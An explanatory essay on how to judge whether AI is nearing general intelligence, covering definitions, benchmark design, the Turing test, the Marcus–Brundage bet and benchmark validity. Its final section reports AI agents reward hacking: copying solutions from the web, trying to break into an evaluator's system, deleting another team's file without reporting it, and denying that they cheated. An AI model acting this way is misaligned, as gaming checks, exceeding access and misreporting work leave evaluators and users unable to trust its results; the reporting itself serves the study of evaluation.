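# Tests for judging whether AI is approaching general intelligence

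## What do people mean by general intelligence, and what is a test of it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for AI with roughly the breadth and adaptability of human intelligence. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute recalled in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* (2024) that the term caught on around the turn of the century among computer scientists who felt that their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess. Researchers have never agreed on an exact definition, or on a test that would settle whether a given system qualifies. They do have many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and AI systems now do very well on many of them. Despite these scores, sceptics doubt that current systems have general intelligence or are close to it.

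The disagreement became unusually public in September 2026. On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Brockman told reporters "I think we're there" but left readers to decide for themselves (The Next Web, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, 2026). Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI used to train Astra, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. It was his second such declaration of the year, according to TechSpot (2026). In the first, he cited the popularity of AI agents, which are models that act over many steps with tools such as a browser or files.

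*Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. Brockman did mention evidence, tying the "AGI era" to computer use, meaning Astra's ability to operate ordinary software (Fortune, 2026), but he did not say how much computer use would be enough. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (2026), he allowed that people "have their own definition" and guessed that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. This is a forecast about opinion, so it could come true without any measurement of the models.

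Others close to the event were more reserved. Astra had come close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. But the ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the benchmark, declined to call the model AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society.

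### Three families of definition

Under one family of definitions, a system has general intelligence if it matches people across the range of cognitive tasks. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers led by Meredith Ringel Morris proposed a version of this, described in Scientific American. They graded systems as "Emerging", "Competent", "Expert", "Virtuoso" or "Superhuman", and separately classified each as narrow or general. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. ChatGPT counted in 2023 as "emerging AGI" because it did about as well as an unskilled person, or somewhat better, on a wide range of tasks that need no body. The researchers did not specify which tasks to use, or how many a system must handle to count as general, so two people who accept the scheme could still place the same model at different levels.

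A second family of definitions is based on work. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". An advantage of this definition is that evidence can come from outside the laboratory, since employers and clients have their own reasons to notice whether a job got done. But Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that the definition contains a value judgement. What counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and the definition gives no weight to care or ethical judgement that nobody pays for. It also doesn't exclude physical work, although most people who discuss AGI today are thinking of what a person could do at a computer.

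The remaining family is about learning. ARC Prize defines an AGI as a system that could learn anything a person can, with no more experience or effort than a person needs. How much experience a system needs to become good at something new matters much more here than what it already knows.

A system can satisfy one of these definitions and fail another. Suppose a company trained a separate AI for each occupation, using millions of worked examples for each. If together they outperformed people at most paid work, they would meet the definition in OpenAI's charter. But they might need another million examples to learn a newly invented job that a new employee could learn in an afternoon, which would leave them far from AGI in ARC Prize's sense. Another system might work out an unfamiliar game in minutes but fail to keep track of a week-long project. Astra's launch results slightly resemble this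 second case. Beside its ARC-AGI-3 score, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, which was the highest score of any model in the table. Mitchell described a third mismatch when she told Scientific American that a machine that passes the bar exam will not necessarily be able to do what a person with the same mark could do.

People can agree about what a model does and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates AGI to the first large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, which learned from vast amounts of text to predict the next word. He told Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026) that these models were clumsy, but people could ask them to do almost anything. He treats generality and level of ability as separate. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness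 replies that a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the entire internet first. Agüera y Arcas is talking about breadth and Bach about efficiency, so no test result could settle their disagreement until they agreed which of the two to test.

Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego make the fullest academic case that AGI is already here, and they also begin with the definition. In a *Nature* commentary, which Erika Johnson summarised for the university, they argue that general intelligence requires breadth across domains and real competence within them, but not perfection or mastery of everything, because no individual person has either. They conclude that if individual humans have general intelligence, current language models have it too. To reject that conclusion, a sceptic has to name something that ordinary people can do and the models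 cannot, and propose a test for it.

### How a modern test works

A hypothetical benchmark has 200 bookkeeping tasks. In one of them, the AI gets a prompt (the written instruction that starts the task) to compare a theatre club's bank statement with a folder of forty receipts and write a file listing every payment that has no receipt. The designers know there are five such payments and list them in an answer key that the AI never receives.

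A language model by itself can only take in data and produce more of it, usually text. To open a folder, it needs a harness, the software that feeds it information, carries out its actions and manages its memory. The model and harness together make up the agent. The harness sends the model the prompt and a list of available actions. The model outputs a request to open the bank statement, and the harness opens it and sends back the contents. The model then outputs a request for the first receipt, and so on for perhaps sixty exchanges.

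All of this material accumulates in the model's context, the text and other data it can take into account at one time. When the context fills, the harness may drop the oldest material, let the model keep notes, or replace the whole history with a summary (called compaction). If the summary omits receipt number 12, the agent may wrongly report that payment as missing a receipt, and the fault is partly the harness's. Such choices can change a score substantially. ARC Prize published two headline results for Astra on the same set of games, 62.7% with a plain harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own memory features.

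Suppose the agent finally writes its file, which names four of the five payments. An all-or-nothing scoring rule gives this attempt zero, while a rule with partial credit might give it 80%. The club's treasurer, who needs the complete list, would probably prefer the stricter rule. The designers must also decide how many attempts to allow. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without seeing its source code, OpenAI reported that Astra solved 88.0% of tasks on a single attempt and 99.2% within four. The higher number is much more informative if a user can tell which of the four attempts succeeded.

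The agent might average 71% across the 200 tasks. To interpret that score, the designers need a human baseline, the measured performance of people on the same test. If professional bookkeepers average 90% and volunteers from the general public average 50%, the agent is well below or well above human level depending on which group is the baseline. Rebecca Johnson raised this objection in Information Age to another of OpenAI's definitions, "generally smarter than humans", asking "Which humans? Smarter at what?" The people and the agent also need to take the test under similar conditions. People who worked from memory under a time limit are a poor comparison for an agent that could write and run its own code.

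The designers would also be wise to publish only some of their tasks. Developers need public examples to understand the format, but anything on the internet can end up in a model's training data, and a model that has seen the answers may only be recalling them. Testers call this contamination. ARC-AGI-3 divides its 135 games into public, semi-private and fully private sets (ddxgz, *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, 2026). Designers can also write new questions. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because earlier exposure to those flaws might have helped, OpenAI built a second version from flaws of the previous three months, and Astra scored 39.0% on it. The newer flaws may have been harder to exploit, so memory may not explain the whole drop, but the first score alone would have been misleading.

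Even a well-protected benchmark can reach saturation, when top scores are so high that it no longer separates one system from another. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the six models in OpenAI's launch table all scored between 92.6% and 96.0%. Saturation shows that the systems have mastered the benchmark's questions, but not how they would handle harder ones or problems that don't come as questions.

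Finally, elicitation is the effort testers make to get a system's best performance through prompts, tools, harness and budget. A low score may mean that the system lacks an ability or that the testers didn't elicit it well. OpenAI reports the maximum score at any effort setting, which is reasonable for finding out what a model can do at its best, but predicting how it will behave in ordinary use requires a different measure.

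### What happened when a machine passed the Turing test

The oldest proposed test shows how these choices can determine what a result means. Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, thought the question "Can machines think?" too vague to discuss. He wrote that settling it by how people commonly use the words would amount to a Gallup poll, so he replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's place. In the version that later became standard, the interrogator talks to one person and one machine and has to pick the person.

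Turing meant the conversation to range widely. His sample questions ask for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a sum and a chess move, and he thought questions and answers could cover almost any field of human endeavour. He also foresaw that a machine might have to hide its strengths by making deliberate mistakes in arithmetic. The answer to his sample sum comes after a thirty-second pause and is off by a hundred. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes.

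Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of UC San Diego released results in 2025 that went well past that forecast, and published the full study as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers, who took turns as interrogator and human witness. Each interrogator chatted with a person and an AI on a split screen for up to five minutes, then judged which was human. This format is harder for the machine than a chat with one partner, because the interrogator can compare it with a real person. Across 1,023 games, the median conversation was eight messages long.

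Interrogators chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over a real person as the human 73% of the time. That figure depended on a persona prompt, which told the model to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. With a simpler prompt, which gave some background information and told the model it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator it was human, it was chosen in 36% of its games. Jones and Bergen later ran 396 games of fifteen minutes each. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the persona prompt, and it was chosen as the human 59% of the time.

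These are solid results about imitation, and the longer games answer the complaint that five minutes is too short to notice anything. But the results are weak evidence of general intelligence, mainly because of what the interrogators chose to ask and how they reached their verdicts. The interrogators made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They most often based their verdicts on style, such as a typo or a turn of phrase. Not knowing something was a good sign that a witness was human, and verdicts based on it were among the most accurate, so a machine that answered every question correctly would have revealed itself.

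The game also didn't reflect the difference in ability between the two lowest-scoring systems. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules, fooled interrogators 23% of the time. GPT-4o, a vastly more capable model that received only the simpler prompt, fooled them 21% of the time.

Jones and Bergen dispute the conclusion that GPT-4.5 won by superficial tricks. They argue that every AI system needs some kind of instructions, and that a machine must seem more human than most of the people it faces to win most of its games. Both points are fair, but they support the result only as a measure of humanlikeness, which is how Jones and Bergen suggest reading it. Bergen added in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* (2026) that the models could appear human but were less able to work out how to do so on their own.

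Passing the Turing test therefore changed few people's minds on either side. According to Erika Johnson's summary, Chen and his colleagues, who believe that AGI has arrived, put the test on the lowest of their three tiers of evidence, below expert work such as solving PhD-level problems in several fields. Stratechery's interviewer remarked to Brockman that AI had learned to talk like a human long ago, and asked whether it could keep learning.

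## What have sceptics said would change their minds?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the best-known critics of generative AI, has bet money on what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. He published the bet on 30 December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI two months earlier and expected rapid progress. They chose ten tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence that AI had achieved the "general" in artificial general intelligence.

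### The terms of the bet

If AI systems can perform at least eight of the tasks by the deadline, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage picks. If they can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus picks. At odds of 10:1, the bet makes sense for Brundage only if he thinks he has at least a 91% chance of winning. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the 54 people who had answered *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance.

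A panel of judges acceptable to both Marcus and Brundage will decide the outcome, and the judges may consult anyone and take months. They will assess whether AI could feasibly do each task at modest cost, set at roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. AI therefore can't fail a task just because no company saw a reason to try it. Ten completely separate systems would not count. Developers may adapt a system to a task to some degree, since people also have to study screenplays before they can write a good one, but they may not build a system for one task alone. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen, partly so that the result would not depend on advances in hardware.

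The table lists the ten tasks and the level of human ability each requires. The judges have not ruled yet, so the last column is an interpretation of the public evidence as of early December 2026. "Untested" means that no known public trial has used terms even roughly similar to the bet's.

| | Task | Human level | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Watch a new mainstream film, follow the twists, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions | Ordinary adult | Untested |
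| 2 | Read a new mainstream novel and reliably answer questions about plot, character and motive, including what the text only implies | Ordinary adult | Partly met |
| 3 | Write engaging short biographies and obituaries to the standard of the New York Times, with no invented facts | Ordinary adult | Untested |
| 4 | Learn the basics of almost any new video game in minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | Ordinary adult | Partly met |
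| 5 | Write cogent, persuasive legal briefs that cite no imaginary cases | Expert | Untested |
| 6 | Reliably write bug-free programs of over 10,000 lines from a plain-language description, without just joining existing libraries together | Expert | Untested |
| 7 | Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human help | The most proficient | Unmet |
| 8 | Write Oscar-calibre screenplays on the same condition | The most proficient | Unmet |
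| 9 | Make Nobel-calibre, paradigm-shifting scientific discoveries on the same condition | The most proficient | Partly met |
| 10 | Translate proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check | The most proficient | Apparently met |

### The evidence so far

On the day OpenAI released Astra, Marcus called the model impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), but said that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. In 2025, he had predicted that no single system would manage more than four by the end of the year. Jessica Taylor marked this prediction correct in *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review of such forecasts, but thought AI could "perhaps" pass the reading task. Since then, the evidence that AI can do the tasks has become much stronger in mathematics and somewhat stronger in games.

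The proof-translation task is the closest to being settled. Its original wording covered arbitrary proofs, but Marcus and Brundage softened it after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns. A system now has to translate 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and get all 20 right. The papers may rely only on theorems and definitions that are already in libraries of formal mathematics or can be traced back to them with limited extra reading.

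In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An unreleased model had produced the proof, and the AGI Society says OpenAI then used Astra to formalise and check it. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. According to Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), the proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for proofs, probably more Lean code than people have ever written. The next day independent mathematicians reported that several proof-checkers had accepted every step.

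Nobody seems to have run the 20-paper trial. Translating a human author's terse argument, which skips steps, may also be harder than formalising a proof that an AI system worked out. But the bet is about whether the task is feasible, and given these two results, it very likely is.

The Riemann proof also bears on the discovery task, which is harder to judge. According to Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, OpenAI had already released 722 manuscripts on 6 October, each solving a well-known open problem. The results are difficult enough to satisfy any sceptic, but there is still dispute over how much of the work people did and whether the discoveries shift any paradigm.

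In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), Marcus called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but said that it had needed months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician. Alpöge's own account, quoted by Mowshowitz in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), partly supports this. Alpöge wrote that he had set up the combination of two ideas in a simplified setting and steered the work to the right analogous case. He added that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line", and that one of its suggestions was enough to make mathematicians fall out of their chairs. So Claude supplied some of the central ideas, but Alpöge chose the direction, which is more than "little or no" human involvement. The 722 manuscripts could be better evidence on this point if OpenAI's staff gave each one much less attention.

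Marcus also objected that nobody had yet drawn any new technique or general lesson from the 250,000-page Riemann proof. He was writing two days after the announcement, so this may change. His more lasting point is that mathematics suits AI unusually well. Lean can check whether each step is valid, and AI systems can draw on a library of over two million lines of formalised mathematics that people spent years building, while biologists have nothing comparable. An equally important result in an experimental science, where a system has to decide which evidence to trust, would make a much stronger case that the task has been met.

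The evidence on the video-game task is hard to assess because it is so varied. Astra had a near-perfect run on ARC-AGI-3, whose games were new to it and came without instructions, and it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. But those games are compact puzzles. An enthusiast also got Astra to complete Portal, a 3D puzzle game, in about 24 hours, at a list price of $571, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*. However, the game was paused while the model was reasoning, and many solutions are available online because Portal dates from 2007.

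*Lumine 2* (Zou, 2026) presents an agent that plays large commercial games in real time from the screen image alone. It finished the main story of Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 hours, then the story of its expansion, Phantom Liberty, which was not part of its training. This is impressive, but the agent had trained on more than 10,000 hours of play across 134 games, and an expansion has a lot in common with its parent game. Zou reports that the agent also made hours of meaningful progress on games that were entirely new to it, and traces its recurring failures to problems with memory and with learning during play, which are now greater difficulties than steering the character.

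The best comparison with people is in *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), for which Li, Qiu and colleagues wrote 20 text games with invented rules, some of them perverse. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't. Players had five or ten attempts at each game. Between 21 and 30 college students tried each one, and the best student's normalised peak score averaged 84.3 across the games. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 80.1, and the older Opus 5 reached 81.8 with Anthropic's own harness.

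Li and colleagues emphasise that the best people still beat every agent. But they compare the agents with the best of two dozen students, chosen separately for each game after the results are in. That is a very demanding standard, and some of those scores will be partly due to luck. The top five students' average is a more useful comparison for the bet, which concerns a task that ordinary adults should manage. That average was 75.1, below both Claude scores, and these models very probably already exceed the level of ordinary adults in text games. However, the bet covers "almost any new video game", which includes much more than text games.

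No AI-written book or screenplay is known to have come near the standard of the prizes, and Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster's August review of their own predictions, mentions in passing that AI agents still wrote poorly. The programming task's 10,000 lines are no longer much of an obstacle after a 17-million-line proof. But Lean automatically rejects an invalid proof, whereas no checker can verify that a program does what a non-expert user meant to ask for.

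### Is the bet a good test?

Brundage can lose no more than two tasks. If the judges find no Pulitzer-calibre books and no Oscar-calibre screenplays, he needs all the others, including the Nobel-calibre discovery. Any set of eight includes at least two of the four tasks at the limits of human ability, so a normal, intelligent adult would fail, as would almost any Nobel laureate. Even the tasks for "ordinary adults" include writing an obituary good enough for the New York Times, which most adults couldn't do.

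A system that passed eight of the ten tasks would give a sceptic very good reason to reconsider. But a system that failed might still have all the abilities of a well-educated adult, so a win for Marcus at the end of 2027 would not show that general intelligence is far off. The film, novel and video-game tasks are the most useful for judging how far off it is, because ordinary people can do them.

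These tasks are also among the easiest to repeat. New films, novels and games come out all the time, which limits the risk that a system has already trained on the test material, and testers could put the same questions to people. But the terms don't set how many films or novels a system must handle, or what share of answers it must get right. Only the proof-translation task has a sample size and a pass mark. The "bug-free" requirement is particularly hard to check, because testing can't show that no bugs remain.

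The prizes are worse tests. A Pulitzer goes to the entry preferred that year, and in 2012 the Pulitzer board considered three fiction finalists and gave no award. Those judging the AI could make the test less arbitrary by mixing AI-written books with recent finalists and asking experienced readers to rank them without knowing which was which. The discovery task seems harder to fix, because Nobel committees often wait decades to find out what a discovery led to, and the AI's judges will have months.

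The forecaster at Planned Obsolescence had similar trouble with criteria they wrote themselves. They had given AI about a 20% chance of writing a paper from scratch in 2026 that was fit for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, but several people objected that the agents couldn't have explained the results well enough to write the papers. The forecaster called the prediction ambiguous, but "beaten in spirit". Marcus and Brundage's judges may face several similar decisions.

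They will also have to decide what counts as one system, because the evidence comes from several. Much of the evidence on games comes from Astra, an unreleased version of Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and Lumine 2 is a specialist game player. For the same reason, the AGI Society declined to credit Astra with the Navier–Stokes proof that another OpenAI model had found. The society assessed Astra against a long list of proposed tests, including the Turing test and the Lovelace Test, which asks whether a machine can create something its designers can't explain. For these two tests, it could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models, and it noted that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on several other proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

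### Sceptics with other demands

An AI system could pass all ten tasks in Marcus and Brundage's bet and still not persuade Yann LeCun, because the bet excludes physical skills. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, was Meta's chief AI scientist when he wrote *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). He argues there that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice because the teenager already has a world model, an internal sense of how things behave. A new driver can therefore predict, without trying it, what would happen if the car took a bend too fast. LeCun thinks machines should acquire such models largely by observation and use them to plan. On this view, the evidence to look for is a machine that learns a new physical skill with about as little practice as a person needs.

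Marcus made a related complaint in December 2025, when he said that large language models lack world models and are only a "dress rehearsal" for AGI, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*. Nine months later, ARC Prize reported that Astra had built compact symbolic models of the puzzle games as it played, noting, for example, the lengths of mechanisms and which control did what. Marcus called this "extraordinarily vindicating", because he had long argued that AI needed symbolic models of this kind, and said that the key question was now how robust the ability is. He had conceded a specific point in response to evidence. LeCun's demand is harder to meet, because a moving car on a wet road is much harder to describe in notes than a puzzle on a grid.

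Other sceptics ask for abilities closer to everyday work. François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, wants to see AI learn unfamiliar tasks as efficiently as people do. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel looks for AI that improves on the job, and the computer scientist Andrew Ng has proposed testing AI on the open-ended work of a new employee.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that any test could mark the arrival of AGI. *AGI Is Not a Milestone* (2025) contrasts it with the first nuclear explosion, which was unmistakable and mattered at once. They expect no such moment with AI, because its economic effects depend on how quickly organisations change the way they work. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* puts transformative effects "on the timescale of decades". They even allowed that it wasn't crazy to call o3, an OpenAI model of early 2025, AGI,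 but attributed this more to the term than to the model. They could accept Brockman's announcement and still deny that much follows from it. To change their minds, one would need to show that AI was spreading through the economy far faster than earlier technologies did.

Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, reject the term itself. They argue that it has no precise meaning and that its definitions mostly serve the financial interests of the people trying to build it. No test score could answer that objection. Test scores can still be valid, though, because whether an AI system can follow a new film or write a sound legal brief is a clear enough question without the term "AGI".

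### The case that AGI has already arrived

In their *Nature* commentary of February 2026, discussed in the previous section, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue that sceptics are wrong to wait for a single decisive test. No such test settles whether a person is intelligent. We grow more confident as we see more of what someone can do, and Chen and his colleagues want to judge machines in the same way. They judged that AI had already met their first two tiers of evidence, conversation and expert work. They don't require the third, superhuman tier, which consists of revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, because very few people would meet it.

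Johnson also summarises their answers to the usual objections. Language models make things up, but people have false memories and biases, and we still consider them intelligent. Language models have no bodies, but Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Industry would like perfect reliability, instant learning and revolutionary discoveries, but no individual human needs them to count as intelligent. This last point is a serious problem for the Marcus–Brundage bet, which requires bug-free code, faultless citations and Nobel-calibre science.

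Their method of accumulating evidence works less well for AI than for people, though, because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who can solve research-level mathematics problems can almost certainly also handle routine office software, so we rarely bother to check. We do have to check with AI, because success on expert tasks doesn't guarantee competence at things most people find easier. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, but 41.4% on AutomationBench, the test of professional work. Chen and his colleagues could fairly reply that 41.4% means little until someone measures how people do on the same tasks.

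The Hawking example is also limited evidence, because he grew up able-bodied and learned how the physical world works before he fell ill. His life shows that a person can keep their intelligence without being able to move, but not that a system can gain the same understanding from text. Few sceptics insist on instant learning. Chollet and Patel ask for learning at roughly a human pace, which is fair if the standard is what individual humans can do.

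### Have sceptics moved the goalposts?

Marcus told Jensen Huang in September that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" for his claim that AGI had arrived, and pointed to the ten tasks. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. He had helped to write a definition of AGI that requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and the report argues that he then shifted the debate to the ten tasks, several of which look more like tests of superintelligence.

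That complaint is partly right. Marcus has two standards of very different difficulty, and he ought to say which one he means by AGI. But he did not invent the harder one to keep Astra out. He published the ten tasks in December 2024, well before the definition came out in October 2025, and he based them on criteria he had proposed in 2023 and 2024.

People who say AGI has arrived have changed their standards too. Fortune points out that in March, Huang defined AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company. In September he announced its arrival without mentioning that benchmark, and no AI was known to have built such a company.

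It can be reasonable to revise a test after a machine passes it. Transcripts of the Turing test, for example, show that interrogators mostly made small talk and judged by style, which would be a flaw whichever machine had won. A revision is much less convincing if the only objection to the old test is that AI passed it. Critics should publish the new test before they see the results, and check that people whose intelligence nobody doubts can pass it. It also helps if they are willing to make an unfair test easier, as Marcus and Brundage did with the proof-translation task.

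By these standards, someone can admire the Riemann proof and still not call the system that produced it AGI. In 2025, before any machine had proved the Riemann hypothesis, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed as a benchmark for AGI that a system should invent its own conjectures as well as prove existing ones. According to Taylor's collection, he wanted AI to "come up with a new Riemann hypothesis".

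Marcus's response to the proof is more mixed. His objection about human guidance follows the wording of the discovery task, which he had set almost two years earlier. He also remarked that the proof is inelegant and that it hardly moved Anthropic's share price, but neither point is relevant to the terms of the bet, which he didn't mention in that post. He and Brundage could avoid a dispute in 2028 by saying now how much human guidance is too much, and whether a mathematical proof can count as a Nobel-calibre discovery.

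## Why do high benchmark scores often fail to persuade?

Most US states require people to pass a bar exam before they can practise law. Anyone who passes has probably spent years studying law and a lifetime dealing with other people, so a pass is decent evidence of abilities the exam doesn't test, such as calming a frightened client or noticing that two documents in a file contradict each other. A language model with the same mark may have trained on more practice questions than any student could read, and nobody can assume that it has those other abilities too.

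Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. The same exam can have good construct validity for people but poor validity for AI. Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines*, an essay based on her 2025 keynote at the AI conference NeurIPS, explains that exams for people rest on assumptions about how people think. An AI system may reach the same answers by memorising text, adapting the answers to similar questions, or exploiting accidental patterns in the test.

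### Controls from animal and infant psychology

Mitchell wants AI researchers to borrow methods from psychologists who study animals and infants, because those subjects, like AI systems, can't explain how they reached an answer. Her first example is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that answered arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof. Observers suspected his trainer of signalling to him, but Hans did just as well when the trainer was away, and an official investigation in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions and found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had been stopping when he saw small, involuntary changes in the questioner's expression.

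Her second example took much longer to resolve. In 2007, researchers showed infants a puppet struggling to climb a hill. In one scene another puppet helped it up, and in another a different puppet pushed it down. Nearly all the infants reached for the helper afterwards, and the researchers concluded that babies as young as six months prefer those who help others. In 2012 another group noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill only in the helping scene. When they varied which scenes included bouncing, the infants preferred the puppet that appeared with it. The first team published a rebuttal in 2015, but in 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

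Mitchell complains that AI researchers report a model's accuracy but seldom investigate what else could have produced it. One easy check is to change something in the test that shouldn't affect the score. After a 2023 study reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people on several tests of analogy, Mitchell and Martha Lewis rewrote some of the problems with a scrambled alphabet, or with symbols in place of letters. People did about as well as before, while the GPT models did substantially worse. Those models are now very old, so the result doesn't show what current ones can do, but the same check works on any model.

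### Scores that are too high

Much of the best evidence about misleading scores comes from SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark that developers routinely cited when they launched models. It consists of 500 real bug fixes from twelve popular Python projects. Epoch AI, a research group, says it mostly tests whether a model can fix simple bugs in well-known software. An AI agent receives a description of each bug and the code from before the fix. Automated tests that the agent can't see then check its solution.

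OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified but stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 because of contamination. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models about what they remembered. Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's identification number to reproduce details of the problem and the exact fix. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning referred to a feature from a later release of the software. All three models had clearly seen some of the answers, but these findings don't show how many points of their scores came from memory.

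A model can also train on tasks that closely resemble the test without seeing the questions themselves. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues point out in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that a benchmark task has to be precisely specified and automatically checkable. Developers need tasks with the same two properties for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. Some platforms that host benchmarks are also used for training. A model can therefore become excellent at tasks like those in benchmarks while improving much less at work that can't be specified as precisely.

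The top score on SWE-bench Pro, the intended replacement for SWE-bench Verified, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI had recommended the new benchmark, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after finding that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some of these had tests that were too lenient, but roughly a quarter of all the tasks had unfair requirements or misleading instructions, so a model that relied only on the instructions would struggle to score much above 75%. The best models scored higher than that, perhaps because they guessed well, remembered some fixes, or had learned from similar tasks what such tests usually require. Only the last of these would be training to the test, and nobody has measured how much each contributed. Much of the 57-point rise is probably real improvement in programming.

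Shortcuts are harder to spot because the answer is correct. Mitchell's group gave three reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, a set of simple grid puzzles called ConceptARC and asked them for each answer and the rule behind it. People stated the intended rule for about 90% of their correct answers, compared with about 70% for the models. In the other cases, the models often relied on details unrelated to the concept being tested, such as the numbers that stood for colours in the text version of the puzzle. Measuring only accuracy would have counted all of these answers as successes.

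### Cheating on the task

An agent can satisfy a benchmark's automatic check without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found examples in transcripts from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. GPT-5 found a solution online in three instances, and o3 did so in one.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its own cybersecurity tests and found that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat. GPT-5.4's rate was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a task that AISI had accidentally made impossible. The model attempting it ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation system. Asking a model whether it cheated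 isn't a reliable check, because the models didn't consistently admit to it and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

On 1 December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of 20 models on 25 scenarios involving ordinary tasks. It gives the average share of runs in which the agent cheated. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, but its true rate could plausibly be from 1.2% to 7.8%.

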